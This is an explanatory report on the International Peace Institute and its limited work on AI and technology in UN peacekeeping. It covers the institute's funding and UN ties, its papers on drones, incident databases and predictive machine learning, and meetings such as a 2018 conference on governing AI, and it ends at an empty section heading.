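# The International Peace Institute's work on AI, peace and security

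## What the International Peace Institute is and how it works with the UN

The International Peace Institute (IPI) is an independent, non-profit think tank in New York. Its researchers study how governments can prevent and end wars by acting together, mainly through the United Nations (UN), and its staff hold meetings on this with diplomats, UN officials and outside experts. IPI's website lists four main areas of research: multilateral cooperation (cooperation among many countries, usually through international organisations), peace operations and peacebuilding, women in peace and security, and climate and sustainable development. IPI has no separate technology programme, and its work on artificial intelligence (AI) is a minor part of its other programmes. This work consists of a few papers on technology in UN peacekeeping, some meetings, including a 2018 conference on AI, and a handful of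 articles in IPI's online publication, the Global Observatory.

### Origins and leadership

The American philanthropist Ruth Forbes Young and the Indian major general Indar Jit Rikhye founded the organisation in 1970 as the International Peace Academy. Rikhye had commanded UN peacekeepers and advised the UN Secretary-General on military matters. U Thant, the Burmese diplomat who was Secretary-General at the time, supported the project. *International Peace Academy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia SourceWatch, reproduces a later account in which the Academy credits both U Thant and Young as its main inspiration. Some of the founders came from inside the UN, but they wanted an institution "free from official constraints".

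The Academy began as a kind of school that trained military officers and diplomats for UN peacekeeping, according to the International Peace Institute's *2019 Annual Report* (2020). Rikhye put civilians and soldiers through the same courses. The grants listed on *International Peace Institute*, a page kept by the MacArthur Foundation, a large private American funder, show roughly how the remit then widened. In 1987 the foundation paid for research to support the training of peacekeeping forces. By the late 1990s it was paying for research on peacebuilding (helping a country avoid a return to war), and in 2001 it paid for a study of the UN's role against terrorism. The Academy took its present name in 2008 because research had by then become its main business. Work on climate finance and global health came later still. Between November 2023 and late 2024, IPI held five closed retreats for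 the diplomats negotiating a pandemic treaty.

Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat, has been IPI's president since 2021, and the programme of a 2026 conference, SNF Nostos' *Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein*, still lists him as president. Jean Todt, a former president of the international motor sport federation, chairs the board. Zeid's predecessor, the Norwegian diplomat Terje Rød-Larsen, resigned in October 2020 over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender. One of Epstein's foundations had given IPI $375,000 in 2012. The board called a connection with Epstein "repugnant to the institution's core values" and commissioned an audit from the accounting firm KPMG.

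### The UN bodies and documents behind IPI's work

All 193 member states sit in the UN General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions carry political weight, but most are not binding. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats and a veto. Its decisions can bind every member state. The Council also sets the mandates of most peace operations, which are military or civilian field missions that the UN sends to help prevent, contain or end a conflict. The Secretariat, the UN's staff under the Secretary-General, runs these missions day to day.

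Governments negotiate over autonomous weapon systems mainly at a forum in Geneva. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The governments in the forum have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons.

Several more recent UN initiatives come up repeatedly in IPI's papers, meetings and articles on technology. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres published the New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief on preventing conflict that also covers new technologies. Its proposals to governments were not binding. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, sets out governments' shared commitments on digital cooperation and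 AI.

Then, in August 2025, the Assembly passed a resolution creating the Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts who assess the existing evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts each year. Its companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments and other parties. The first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has regulatory power. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs explained in the IPI Global Observatory that both ideas came from an advisory body on AI that Guterres had set up in 2023.

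### Close to the UN, but outside it

IPI's offices are at 777 United Nations Plaza, across the street from UN headquarters. The address doesn't imply official status, since New York University's Center on International Cooperation also has a floor in the building. IPI's personal ties to the UN matter more. Zeid was the UN's human rights chief from 2014 to 2018 and had earlier been Jordan's ambassador to the UN. He began his career as a peacekeeper in the former Yugoslavia, according to the biography in the Women's International Forum's *UN80*. At the end of 2024, Todt was also the Secretary-General's special envoy for road safety. Dirk Druet, a non-resident fellow who writes on peacekeeping and technology, is a former UN official.

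The International Peace Institute's *Annual Report* (2024) lists thirty members of its International Advisory Council. Seventeen were their countries' ambassadors to the UN at the time, including those of France, Germany, Brazil and Bangladesh, and another was a serving UN assistant secretary-general. The council is separate from the board of directors, which governs the institute.

Legally, though, IPI is a private American charity, not a UN agency, and its recommendations do not bind any government. The entry *International Peace Institute* in On Think Tanks' directory of policy institutes lists its institutional affiliations as none. When IPI calls itself a "trusted partner" of the UN, it is describing a working relationship.

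IPI's work with the UN is most visible in peacekeeping. It runs workshops for delegates to the C34, the General Assembly committee that negotiates recommendations on how peacekeeping missions should work. With Canada, it also manages a fund that lets diplomats from poorer countries join the committee's yearly field visit, which in 2024 went to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. For the Security Council, IPI and partner organisations have held more than forty workshops since 2016 on what the mandates of particular missions should prioritise. In 2016, the president of the General Assembly circulated an IPI report to member states before a debate on peace and security, and the director of IPI's peace operations centre briefed the Security Council on another, according to IPI's *2016 Annual Report*.

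Claims that IPI influenced outcomes call for more caution because most come from IPI's own reports to its supporters. In 2024, for example, IPI helped small states coordinate their positions in the negotiations on the Pact for the Future, and it says this work contributed to a bloc of 63 countries that submitted joint positions. IPI was clearly involved, but it is harder to tell how much difference it made, since governments had their own reasons to band together and Singapore was a partner in the effort.

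### Who pays

By IPI's own account, governments provide roughly 70% of its annual funds and philanthropic foundations 22%. The rest comes from companies, individuals and members of the board. These are rounded shares for a typical year, and the mix can shift a good deal. CharityWatch's *International Peace Institute* (2025), a rating by an American charity watchdog, quotes the institute's audited accounts: in 2023 two foreign governments, which CharityWatch does not name, supplied 45% of all contributions, while in 2022 a single foundation had supplied 30%. CharityWatch put total contributions for 2023 at about $5 million and spending at about $7.6 million, so the two governments gave something over $2 million between them. (Elsewhere on the same page CharityWatch puts government funding at no more than 24% of cash revenue. That is hard to square with the audit, unless the category leaves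 out foreign governments.)

Norway has been a large donor to IPI. The newspaper Verdens Gang reported in 2020 that the Norwegian foreign ministry had given it 130 million kroner over the years. The MacArthur Foundation made a new three-year grant of $750,000 in 2026.

France is the donor most worth noting for IPI's work on technology. Its Ministry of Armed Forces funds the Peacekeeping Observatory, a series of IPI papers that includes Sarfati (2023), *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations*. IPI discloses this funding on the paper's first page. The ministry also co-hosted the series' annual workshop in 2024. France has a stake in the subject because, as a permanent member of the Security Council, it votes on peacekeeping mandates and can veto them.

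A funder can shape research by choosing which subjects to pay for, without changing any findings, as a defence ministry does when it funds a series on peacekeeping. Readers should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from what the series leaves out. But the funding line is no evidence that French officials chose or approved what the authors wrote. Sarfati, a former IPI analyst, criticises the UN's peacekeeping department for deploying new tools before working out their purpose, so IPI does let its authors criticise its closest partner. Because that paper is about the UN's databases, it does not show whether an author in the series could be as blunt about French policy.

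### Papers, meetings and articles

IPI planned to publish more than twenty papers in 2024. Policy papers, the longest kind, present original research, often based on interviews, and end with recommendations to governments, the UN or civil society. Issue briefs, such as Sarfati's paper, are shorter and introduce a debate already under way. Meeting notes record what participants discussed at an IPI event. Only one publication on the 2024 list, Druet's brief on cybersecurity in peace operations, was mainly about technology.

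Most of the International Peace Institute's output, by number, is meetings. It counted 75 events in 2024, most of them at its own office, and worked with 66 partners on them. Foreign governments' missions to the UN often co-hosted. Some events are public and broadcast on video. Others are off the record so that diplomats can try out ideas without committing their governments to them. Outsiders usually learn about these only from a title or a short note. Three of the 2024 event titles concerned technology or digital policy, and none mentioned AI.

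The Global Observatory publishes short analyses and interviews. Its contributors are mostly academics, officials and journalists from outside IPI, though IPI staff also write for it. In spring 2026, its AI topic page listed three articles.

IPI distances itself from the views in most of what it publishes. Sarfati's paper, like others in the series, carries a notice that the views are the author's and "not necessarily those of the International Peace Institute". The notice on the IPI Global Observatory is more categorical and attributes the views to "the contributors and not IPI". The difference fits how the two kinds of text are produced. Sarfati thanks outside reviewers and several IPI staff members who helped to finish her paper, so the institute contributed to it and put its name on the cover, even though it did not adopt her conclusions. A Global Observatory article is evidence of what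 its author thinks and of what IPI's editors considered worth publishing. IPI events are even weaker evidence of the institute's own position, because speakers represent themselves or a government, and a meeting note is a record of a conversation.

The institute's own views appear in its annual reports, on its website and in statements by its president and board. In its annual report for 2024, IPI took positions on the Middle East, climate finance and the future of peacekeeping, but not on AI.

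## Reports on technology in peacekeeping and conflict prevention

IPI published reports on new technology for peacekeepers in 1980 and 1983, under its earlier name. Its papers from 2013 to 2024 deal mostly with ordinary equipment and software, such as drones, mobile phones and databases. AI comes up in a few places: speech recognition, social media monitoring, and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify or predict new cases.

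### Dorn's case for better-equipped missions

Walter Dorn's *Smart Peacekeeping* (2016) made the most enthusiastic case for new technology. Dorn, a professor of defence studies in Canada, served on the UN's expert panel on peacekeeping technology in 2014, and his paper builds on the panel's recommendations.

Dorn argued that the Security Council had kept giving missions more tasks without the tools to match. Most UN monitoring still relied on the human eye, sometimes with binoculars. Many atrocities happen at night, but the UN had only older night-vision devices unless a well-equipped army brought better ones. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), troops from Malawi, South Africa and Tanzania served in the same combat brigade but could not reach each other by radio, so the mission kept them in separate areas.

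Drones are Dorn's main example of success. The UN mission in the DRC first asked for them after the 2006 elections, but two rounds of bidding failed and the first official flight was not until December 2013. The drones then helped troops find rebel camps and avoid ambushes. During an exercise on Lake Kivu in May 2014, people watching the drone images noticed a sinking passenger boat and guided rescuers, who saved fifteen people. Drones were clearly useful in these cases, but Dorn did not compare attacks on civilians in places with and without them, so it is unclear how much protection they added.

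Most peacekeepers come from developing countries whose armies have little equipment of this kind. Dorn therefore proposed a role for "technology-contributing countries", which would lend or donate equipment, train other countries' troops or send specialists, whether or not they also sent many soldiers. The expert panel adopted his term, and the United States and Singapore later applied it to themselves. Critics feared that the arrangement would widen the gap between well-equipped and poorly equipped contingents. Dorn expected it to narrow, because the contributors would train and equip the troops who lacked technology. He was more worried that donors would hand over equipment and leave nobody able to maintain it, and he wanted their experts to stay until UN staff or troops had learned to run it.

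Dorn also wanted missions to adopt what he called "participatory peacekeeping", in which the people they protect send in warnings and observations and receive information in return. His model was a network in the DRC, where the mission gave local leaders mobile phones so they could call when they saw danger. The mission later handed out SIM cards instead, which Dorn attributed to the effort of repairing phones.

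In another IPI paper, *Responsible Management and Use of Data in UN Peace Operations*, Oksamytna (2023) gives a more troubling account of the same network. The new phones worsened tensions within and between communities and made it easy for armed groups to spot people who cooperated with the UN. A free phone also gave people a reason to join even if they were badly placed to give warnings. In Mali, where civilians feared reprisals, the mission could not use this model and took two years to set up a free hotline instead.

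To keep innovation going, Dorn suggested a yearly audit of progress and "tech scouts" at UN headquarters to look for useful products. In the field, he wanted missions to test equipment, run pilot projects with willing troop contributors and record what had failed. Outside partners matter for testing because UN rules bar the organisation from testing technology it has not bought. A government could demonstrate a product in a mission, and the UN could then buy a suitable version on the open market.

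Some governments had reasons to resist such technology. Countries that supply troops feared that machines would replace their soldiers and reduce the payments they receive. Host governments feared spying, and a UN official told Dorn that South Sudan's president had rejected drones in 2014 for this reason. Dorn thought the fear about troop numbers was unfounded, since missions rarely have all the personnel the Council authorises, but he accepted the need for firm rules on surveillance. He mentioned AI only in passing, mainly in a warning about "lethal autonomous robots", and few of his recommendations depend on it.

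### From incident report to response

Seven years later, Sarfati looked at how missions had used their new tools, and her account is much less hopeful. She concentrated on the protection of civilians from physical violence, a task the Security Council gives to many missions. Her main interest was early warning, which means collecting and analysing information so that a mission can act before an attack.

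Sarfati drew on UN policies, earlier research, a closed IPI roundtable in June 2023, and interviews and correspondence with UN officials between April and July that year. She does not name the officials or say how many she interviewed. Her evidence is therefore useful for identifying the problems staff face, but weaker for judging how common each one is.

Most problems arise between the first report of a threat and the patrol that might stop it. When villagers tell peacekeepers about a threat from an armed group, a staff member enters the incident in SAGE, the database in which peacekeeping missions have logged incidents since 2015. SAGE, which is not an AI system, is meant to replace scattered documents and spreadsheets with one set of records. Staff from any part of a mission can add to it, either directly or through the joint operations centre, which monitors events around the clock.

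Problems begin when staff enter the data. Sarfati found that missions often had no standard definitions of civilians, incident types or perpetrator types. Oksamytna gives examples from Mali, where some regional offices counted only the survivors of an attack as people affected, while others added the attackers. Some offices recorded peaceful demonstrations as threats to civilians but left out the intimidating presence of armed men. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more violence or just a change in who entered the data.

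Staff then have to check each entry. In the DRC, staff logged hundreds of incidents a day, and in 2023 a single officer managed the data. The Mali mission set up a committee of military and civilian staff, sometimes joined by UN police, which met three times a week to review new entries. According to Oksamytna, this made the data more reliable. Sarfati adds that it took a lot of time, and that the UN had no common system for validating data across missions.

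Once the entry is in SAGE, it can appear on a dashboard of maps, tables and charts. Several missions built dashboards with Power BI, an ordinary Microsoft program. The Mali mission's dashboard on the protection of civilians took in new data from SAGE three times a day. Staff used it to check whether incidents involving civilians tended to coincide with troop rotations, and they found no correlation. There could still be a connection, since Sarfati gives no figures for the comparison and inconsistent records can hide a real pattern.

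The next step is to warn the people who can act. Several missions had an app that sent an alert about a SAGE incident to the relevant parts of the mission and asked them to recommend a response. But each alert had to pass through many layers before it went out. The app also required a lot of training, which is hard to keep up when troops rotate often, and it raised the question of whether peacekeepers would be held accountable for ignoring a warning. Sarfati concluded that the app had not lived up to its promise.

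Even a prompt and accurate warning is useless unless somebody acts on it. Sarfati uses the term "response gap" for the UN's failure to process information and act on it in time. She quotes a report by the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, which found that the UN was moving towards "integrated reporting, but not integrated planning". She argues that a mission that sees an attack coming and does not act has failed at its task, and that its reputation may suffer.

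Mancini (2013) had already described this problem in an IPI volume, *New Technology and the Prevention of Violence and Conflict*, as a "warning-response gap" in conflict prevention generally. The volume, which Mancini edited, contains five studies of tools such as text messages, online maps and big data. In Kenya, local monitors fed reports into a regional warning system, which passed the information up to officials. If the officials did nothing, people in the threatened communities could not act themselves because they had no access to the information. Mancini and his co-author Marie O'Reilly therefore recommended tools that help citizens warn each other directly.

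The chapter on Sudan and South Sudan argues that an instant warning adds little where a mission cannot respond immediately, and that staff do better to spend the time checking the information. Dorn, who is enthusiastic about real-time monitoring, does not address this point. The chapter on big data attributes the gap between warning and response to a lack of political will and to decision-making bodies that have no link to warning systems, problems that faster software would not fix.

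The UN's next attempt to improve its information systems was Unite Aware, a newer platform that extends SAGE and combines a mission's datasets in one interface. Like SAGE, it is mainly a way of organising and displaying data. A first trial in the Central African Republic in 2019 went badly because staff had too little training and nobody had thought enough about maintenance. The UN put more people into a later rollout in Cyprus, where the head of mission began to use the platform's charts in making decisions. (Sarfati also mentions another trial under way in Africa, but places it in the DRC on one page and in the Central African Republic on another.)

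Oksamytna gives an example from Cyprus, where the mission's records showed that seasonal farm work brought more incursions into the buffer zone that divides the island. The mission and other parties used this to plan ahead for the following season. But Cyprus is an easier setting than most, because Unite Aware needs a fast internet connection, which many missions in Africa lack. In 2023, Sarfati saw no clear results from using the platform to protect civilians.

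### Speech recognition and social media

The clearest example of AI in use in Sarfati's paper is a radio project in Mali, where most people get their news from talk radio. With German and Dutch support, the UN mission used speech recognition from a UN innovation lab in Kampala to turn broadcasts in local languages into text. Staff could then search the text for keywords, partly to find hate speech, which can be a sign of coming violence.

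Sarfati does not report how accurate the transcripts were or whether a broadcast ever led the mission to send a patrol, so the project's value for protecting civilians is unknown. Officials at headquarters discussed using the method elsewhere, but many African languages had too little digital text for this kind of analysis.

Missions also used commercial tools to follow social media, mostly to analyse events afterwards. The tools could not locate a threat precisely enough to guide a patrol, and none could monitor WhatsApp, which Sarfati considers perhaps the biggest channel for disinformation and hate speech in many places. When a mission found disinformation, staff often had to rely on their own contacts at the social media companies to get anything done about it. For this point, Sarfati draws partly on a 2022 IPI paper by Albert Trithart on disinformation against peacekeepers.

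### Could SAGE data predict attacks?

Duursma and Karlsrud (2020), in *Predict and prevent*, argued that machine learning could use SAGE data to forecast violence. SAGE records troop movements, rising tension, abductions and protests as well as armed attacks. A model could learn which combinations of these events tend to come before violence and estimate where it is likely to break out next. In the policy brief *Predictive peacekeeping*, they argued that poor data held back existing forecasting tools and that the UN had a strong advantage in data.

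In 2023, Sarfati took a much less favourable view of the data, writing that it did not allow for prediction and could at best support the analysis of past events or general trends. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Peacekeepers record many small events that never reach the news, so SAGE can be richer than other datasets and still too inconsistent to forecast an attack on a particular village. The policy brief was also written while missions were still adopting SAGE, whereas Sarfati could ask people who had used it for years. But she relied on officials' judgement and did not test a model. It would take a trial on real SAGE records to show how inconsistent the data can be before forecasts stop being useful.

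The UN Operations and Crisis Centre, the headquarters office that maintains SAGE, had already shared data with machine-learning researchers at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, to find out whether AI could help with early warning. GESDA's *Peering into the future of conflict prevention with predictive peacebuilding* reports that the Swiss ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 about progress on a prototype. The statement is a sign of official interest, but it does not show that the forecasts are good enough to use in deciding where to send troops.

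Sarfati accepts that AI could help missions weigh many causes of violence at once. She worries that a model trained on biased records will repeat and reinforce the bias. If patrols rarely visit a forested district, for instance, few incidents there will reach SAGE. A model could then rate the district as safe and steer patrols away from it. She also points out that a forecast does nothing to close the response gap.

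Oksamytna describes a more modest use of machine learning, in which software would pull incidents out of written reports and enter them in SAGE. Staff would then have more time to check the data, which would help a lot in a mission with one officer and hundreds of entries a day. Language models have become much better at this since 2023, though a mission would still have to decide what counts as an incident. When Oksamytna wrote, the UN had general principles for the ethical use of AI but no guidelines for AI in peace operations.

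### Risks to the people in the data

Collecting more data can endanger civilians, because a database of victims and witnesses is an obvious target for hackers. Sarfati argued that missions would have to strengthen their cybersecurity as they came to rely on such systems. The institute followed this up with Dirk Druet's brief on cybersecurity, which examines the strategic position of peace operations rather than technical tools (International Peace Institute, 2024).

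Oksamytna shows that the existing safeguards were uneven. One UN official told Oksamytna that the organisation's data-storage systems "are a sieve". In Mali, human rights staff removed personal details about witnesses and survivors before passing on reports, but the military emailed daily reports that included the names, contact details and physical descriptions of civilians whom patrols had met. The mission in South Sudan published a map of local projects that named its partners and sometimes showed their photographs.

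Even with names removed, patterns in combined data can expose an ethnic or social group to attack. This matters for machine learning, which works on such patterns. ETH Zürich keeps the SAGE data on a secure research platform, but Oksamytna expected the UN to need rules on privacy and ownership as similar partnerships multiplied. Consent is also difficult. Residents had few ways to object when the mission in the Central African Republic put security cameras in a high-crime neighbourhood of the capital.

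### Choosing tools to fit a goal

In September 2021, the UN launched its Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping. According to Computer Weekly, its goals include a clearer picture of threats, an integrated approach to misinformation and hate speech, and responsible use of technology. Annika Hansen and Naomi Miyashita wrote about the strategy in IPI's Global Observatory that month. In a passage that Sarfati quotes, they argued that technology alone would make no difference and that peacekeeping's working culture also had to change.

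Sarfati's main criticism is that this digital programme has no "theory of change" for protecting civilians, meaning an account of how a given tool is supposed to lead to a given result. She proposes that the UN first set long-term goals for protection and then work backwards to the technology that would serve them. She gives no worked example, but for the response gap, the UN might start with the time a patrol needs to reach a threatened village. It could then find that the patrol needs a helicopter or a shorter chain of command rather than another dashboard.

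Mac Ginty and Firchow (2024) take the doubt further in *The data myth*, which they wrote for an academic journal, not for IPI. The two peace researchers question whether more, faster or more impartial data leads to better peace policy at all.

The UN mission in Mali, which supplied much of the evidence in both Sarfati's and Oksamytna's papers, closed at the end of 2023 after Mali's government asked it to leave. Sarfati had warned that the mission's methods might be lost when it closed, because the UN had not made them standard across missions.

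Outside researchers have since gained better access to UN data. Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025), who work on conflict forecasting, welcomed the UN Peace and Security Data Hub, a source of open data on peace operations. Much of the UN's internal data had been fragmented and hard to obtain. Open access makes research easier, but it does not correct errors in how incidents were logged.

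A recent example from South Sudan is closer to what Sarfati had in mind, because the UN mission there identified a specific problem before it chose a tool. UN Peacekeeping's *Why Peacekeeping needs digital transformation* describes how floods affected more than 700,000 people in the country in 2024 and worsened conflict over land and resources. The mission's climate and security adviser decided that better data could help, and the mission built a flood dashboard, which is a database rather than an AI system.

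## Meetings on technology and AI governance

Two of IPI's papers on technology in peacekeeping are linked to meetings at the institute. Walter Dorn briefed diplomats at a roundtable there in January 2015, a year before *Smart Peacekeeping* came out. That roundtable has its own published summary, which makes it the best documented of IPI's meetings on technology. Sarfati's paper drew on a closed roundtable in June 2023, which outsiders know of mainly through the paper. A conference in June 2018 is the only meeting at IPI known to have been mainly about AI.

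### The 2015 roundtable on peacekeeping technology

In June 2014 the heads of the UN's peacekeeping and field support departments asked a panel of experts how technology could make missions more effective. Carrying out much of the panel's advice would depend on governments, which pay for missions, supply the troops and, as hosts, can refuse equipment such as drones. On 29 January 2015, just before the release of the panel's report, IPI brought the panel together with member states, UN officials and researchers.

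According to the International Peace Institute's three-page summary of the meeting, *Technology and Innovation in UN Peacekeeping* (2015), Denmark's ambassador, Ib Petersen, opened the discussion. Jane Holl Lute, who chaired the panel, and Dorn, one of its members, then presented the findings and took questions.

The panel wanted governments to agree, as a minimum standard, that no mission should deploy without the technology essential to its success. It also wanted equipment to be cheap, widely available, easy to maintain in the field, and to cover a clearly identified need. Sarfati found that the last condition was still unmet in 2023.

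One example was the rebel group M23 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which set up a Facebook group in 2012 to win support and post photographs of abuses by government soldiers. Another was Mali, where armed groups' improvised bombs had killed 27 peacekeepers in 2014 alone. Water is heavy to transport, and a mission could use technology to find a safe source near its base without draining the one the local community used. The summary does not mention AI.

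Participants raised several objections. Host governments and countries that supply troops worried that missions would use surveillance equipment for spying. The panel replied that the UN should set rules for collecting and using information and be open about its more sophisticated equipment. Others asked how the benefits could reach everyone when more than a hundred countries contribute troops. In Mali, European soldiers with some of the world's most advanced equipment were serving alongside Chadians in pickup trucks. Local people might also fear that drones carried weapons, or that someone would use the information to single them out. One panellist warned of "analysis paralysis and the fog of more" if missions collected more information than they could analyse.

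The panel had already finished its report, so the roundtable could affect how governments received the advice but could hardly change the advice itself. The summary names no government that objected and mentions no government commitments. Dorn discussed the first two objections, about spying and unequal equipment, in his 2016 paper, though he could have heard both in many other places.

The French government sponsored the roundtable, and its defence ministry published the summary on its website as one of the studies it commissions from outside institutes.

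### Who organised the 2018 conference

The conference "Governing Artificial Intelligence" took place at IPI's offices on 22 June 2018. The agenda, the International Peace Institute's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists thirty people for a full day of talks but does not identify an organiser.

The main organiser was probably the Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University (UNU), a think tank within the UN system. James Cockayne, the head of UNU's New York office, was to welcome the guests together with IPI's events manager. Five weeks later, Eleonore Pauwels, a UNU researcher who was also on the programme, called the event the centre's own symposium in *The Ethical Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence* (Pauwels, 2018). She did not name IPI or give the exact date, but the timing, the speakers and the location opposite UN headquarters all match. IPI provided the rooms,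 and its vice president, Adam Lupel, was scheduled to moderate the last session. It is therefore safer to call this a UNU conference that IPI hosted than an IPI initiative.

The day was due to begin with keynotes by Greg Corrado, a senior AI researcher at Google, and Fabrizio Hochschild, an assistant secretary-general in António Guterres's office. The agenda then listed five 75-minute sessions, each with four or five speakers who would make opening remarks and then answer questions.

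### The five sessions

The opening session was about whether an "AI race" threatened international peace and security. According to the organisers, at least four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had put AI at the centre of their grand strategies. They outlined two explanations. The first was that competition is inevitable, because in the digital economy the companies and countries with the most users and data tend to gain still more. The second was that governments had distorted an open market by protecting their own industries. If the race is inevitable, UN diplomats can only try to manage it, but if government policies started it, governments could also change those policies. The organisers also asked whether AI could help the UN keep the peace.

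The speakers included Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament; Amandeep Gill, an Indian ambassador who was then chairing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapon systems; Jing de Jong-Chen of Microsoft; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. The programme listed no government officials from the Security Council's five permanent members, in this session or later, although some may have been in the audience. The four national diplomats listed for the day represented Finland, India, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

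The second session was about development. The organisers expected AI to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, but to spread unevenly. They thought that combining AI with biotechnology and large datasets would strongly influence which countries gained and which fell behind. The speakers were Pauwels; Lana Nusseibeh, the Emirati ambassador; and two people based at Chinese institutions, Michael Sung of Fudan University and David Li of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab. The agenda listed no Chinese experts for the session on the AI race.

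The session after lunch was on global public policy. Speakers were to discuss the tension between "permissionless innovation", in which companies may try new things without asking first, and the precautionary principle, under which they hold back while the risks are unclear. They were also to consider what would give AI a "social license", or broad public acceptance. The panel included Francesca Rossi of IBM, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, and an adviser from the New York mayor's data office, who was the only city official of the day.

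The fourth session was titled "Why Should We Design and Deploy Human-Compatible AI?" One speaker, Mark Nitzberg, directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers mostly use "human-compatible" to describe systems designed to act on human preferences. The conference organisers linked the term to human rights and the principles of the UN Charter. These standards differ, since a surveillance system can do what its owner wants and still violate the rights of the people it watches. The other speakers came mainly from the human rights field: Andrew Gilmour of the UN human rights office, Dinah PoKempner of Human Rights Watch, and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League.

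Lupel's closing session was on institutions. The organisers asked what arrangements could reduce the risks of AI, what part the UN should play and what "a concrete effort" would look like. The speakers were Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, and representatives of the World Economic Forum and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. The UN set up the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in 2025, but there is no evidence that the conference contributed to either.

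### What is known of the discussion

The conference agenda shows which questions the organisers chose and which speakers they expected, but not what anyone argued or whether every listed speaker attended. No summary or recording appears to be online, so the fullest account is Pauwels's blog post, which describes three contributions.

Buolamwini showed that facial recognition software failed to make out the features of African Americans. PoKempner argued that it was urgent to examine how specific uses of AI might violate different human rights. Li proposed "AI from the street", in which communities around the world would learn to turn their own data and ideas into AI products.

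All three contributions belong to the sessions on inequality and human rights, which were close to Pauwels's interests. She did not report what Nakamitsu, Gill or anyone else said about security, so only the questions and the speakers' names are known for the session closest to IPI's work on war and peace. Near the end of her account, she called for governments to share knowledge to counter talk of an economic and military AI race, but she did not attribute this idea to anyone at the conference.

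The later work that can be traced took place at UNU. In October 2018, *AI & Global Governance* (Cockayne and Pauwels, 2018) introduced an online platform where researchers, officials and company leaders could debate how to govern AI. The paper repeated the agenda's sentence about a global AI arms race almost word for word and used a version of Li's phrase about AI from the street. The repeated sentence suggests that UNU staff drafted at least part of the agenda. But the paper did not mention the conference, and it traced the platform's mandate to the Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies.

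### Meetings since 2023

The clearest later example is a forum on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and electronic payments that governments and companies can build services on. It was scheduled for the afternoon of 24 September 2024 at IPI, two days after the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. The invitation, the International Peace Institute's *Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024), lists the UN Development Programme and the office of the Secretary-General's envoy on technology as partners. It lists no speakers, and no conclusions from the forum are on record, but IPI streams its public events, so a recording may exist.

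The International Peace Institute lists two other technology meetings in its 2024 annual report. One, "The Innovation Imperative", was about technology and the future of international cooperation. The partners were the government of Qatar, the Doha Forum (a yearly policy conference there) and two research institutes, the Stimson Center and the Global Institute for Strategic Research. A photograph of the partners' representatives suggests that the meeting took place on 26 September.

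The other was a roundtable with Singapore on how small states could manage emerging technologies and "frontier issues". It was part of a project that produced a policy paper on small states, which Lupel also presented to the president of Estonia and the prime minister of Liechtenstein. The roundtable was therefore more clearly connected to governments than the other two meetings were. However, the annual report lists the project's themes as the multilateral system, international law and the global commons, with no mention of technology.

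IPI also held meetings connected with the Summit of the Future, where governments adopted the Compact. One meeting in Addis Ababa was about African perspectives on the summit, but its title does not show whether participants discussed digital policy.

No IPI meeting between 2023 and 2026 on the Scientific Panel on AI or on military AI can be documented. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thin, and a closed meeting could easily have left no public record. The events IPI publicised on social media after the General Assembly opened in September 2025 were about other subjects. IPI worked again with the Doha Forum and the Stimson Center that month, this time on justice.

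Other organizations held public meetings on AI governance. In September 2024, the United Nations University and the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, held a panel with the Swedish and Zambian ambassadors and the head of the International Telecommunication Union. They posted the recording online.

### Candour and its cost

The case for closed meetings is that diplomats can speak more freely in them. For example, at IPI's workshop on Mali in June 2024, a year after the UN mission's abrupt termination, Malian government representatives and senior UN officials discussed what had gone wrong. According to IPI, there had been no comprehensive official assessment until then. It is hard to imagine either side speaking as freely on camera. The same reasoning would apply to military AI, where governments have secrets to protect and may not want rivals to know which limits they would accept.

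However, outsiders cannot check what such a meeting achieved. In 2024 IPI held roundtables on a Security Council exemption that protects humanitarian aid from the effects of sanctions. Its annual report mentions a Chinese delegate who promised to recommend renewing the exemption "as a direct result of the IPI discussions". The claim is unusually specific, but the delegate is anonymous and IPI is the only source. Even a Chinese vote for renewal would not prove that the roundtables had an effect, since China might have supported it anyway.

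Claims of influence are easier to check when they refer to public documents. IPI says it championed the word "safe" in calls for women's "full, equal, safe, and meaningful" participation, and that the Pact for the Future includes the phrase. Readers can look for the word in the Pact and in earlier UN texts, but to judge IPI's influence they would also have to find out who else had asked for it. IPI also reports that the Secretary-General cited its research on sanctions for sexual violence, a claim that is even easier to verify.

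No comparable evidence of influence is known for the meetings on AI and digital policy, and participants' later careers are a poor substitute for it. Gill became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022, and his office was a partner in IPI's forum in 2024, but he was already prominent in the field before he appeared on the 2018 programme.

A published summary without names is a reasonable compromise. The 2015 summary shows that governments feared spying, without naming them, and readers can compare those fears with the rules the UN later adopted. Most of the arguments made at the 2018 conference are not public, though the speakers' names are.

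## Global Observatory articles on AI governance, the Security Council and military AI

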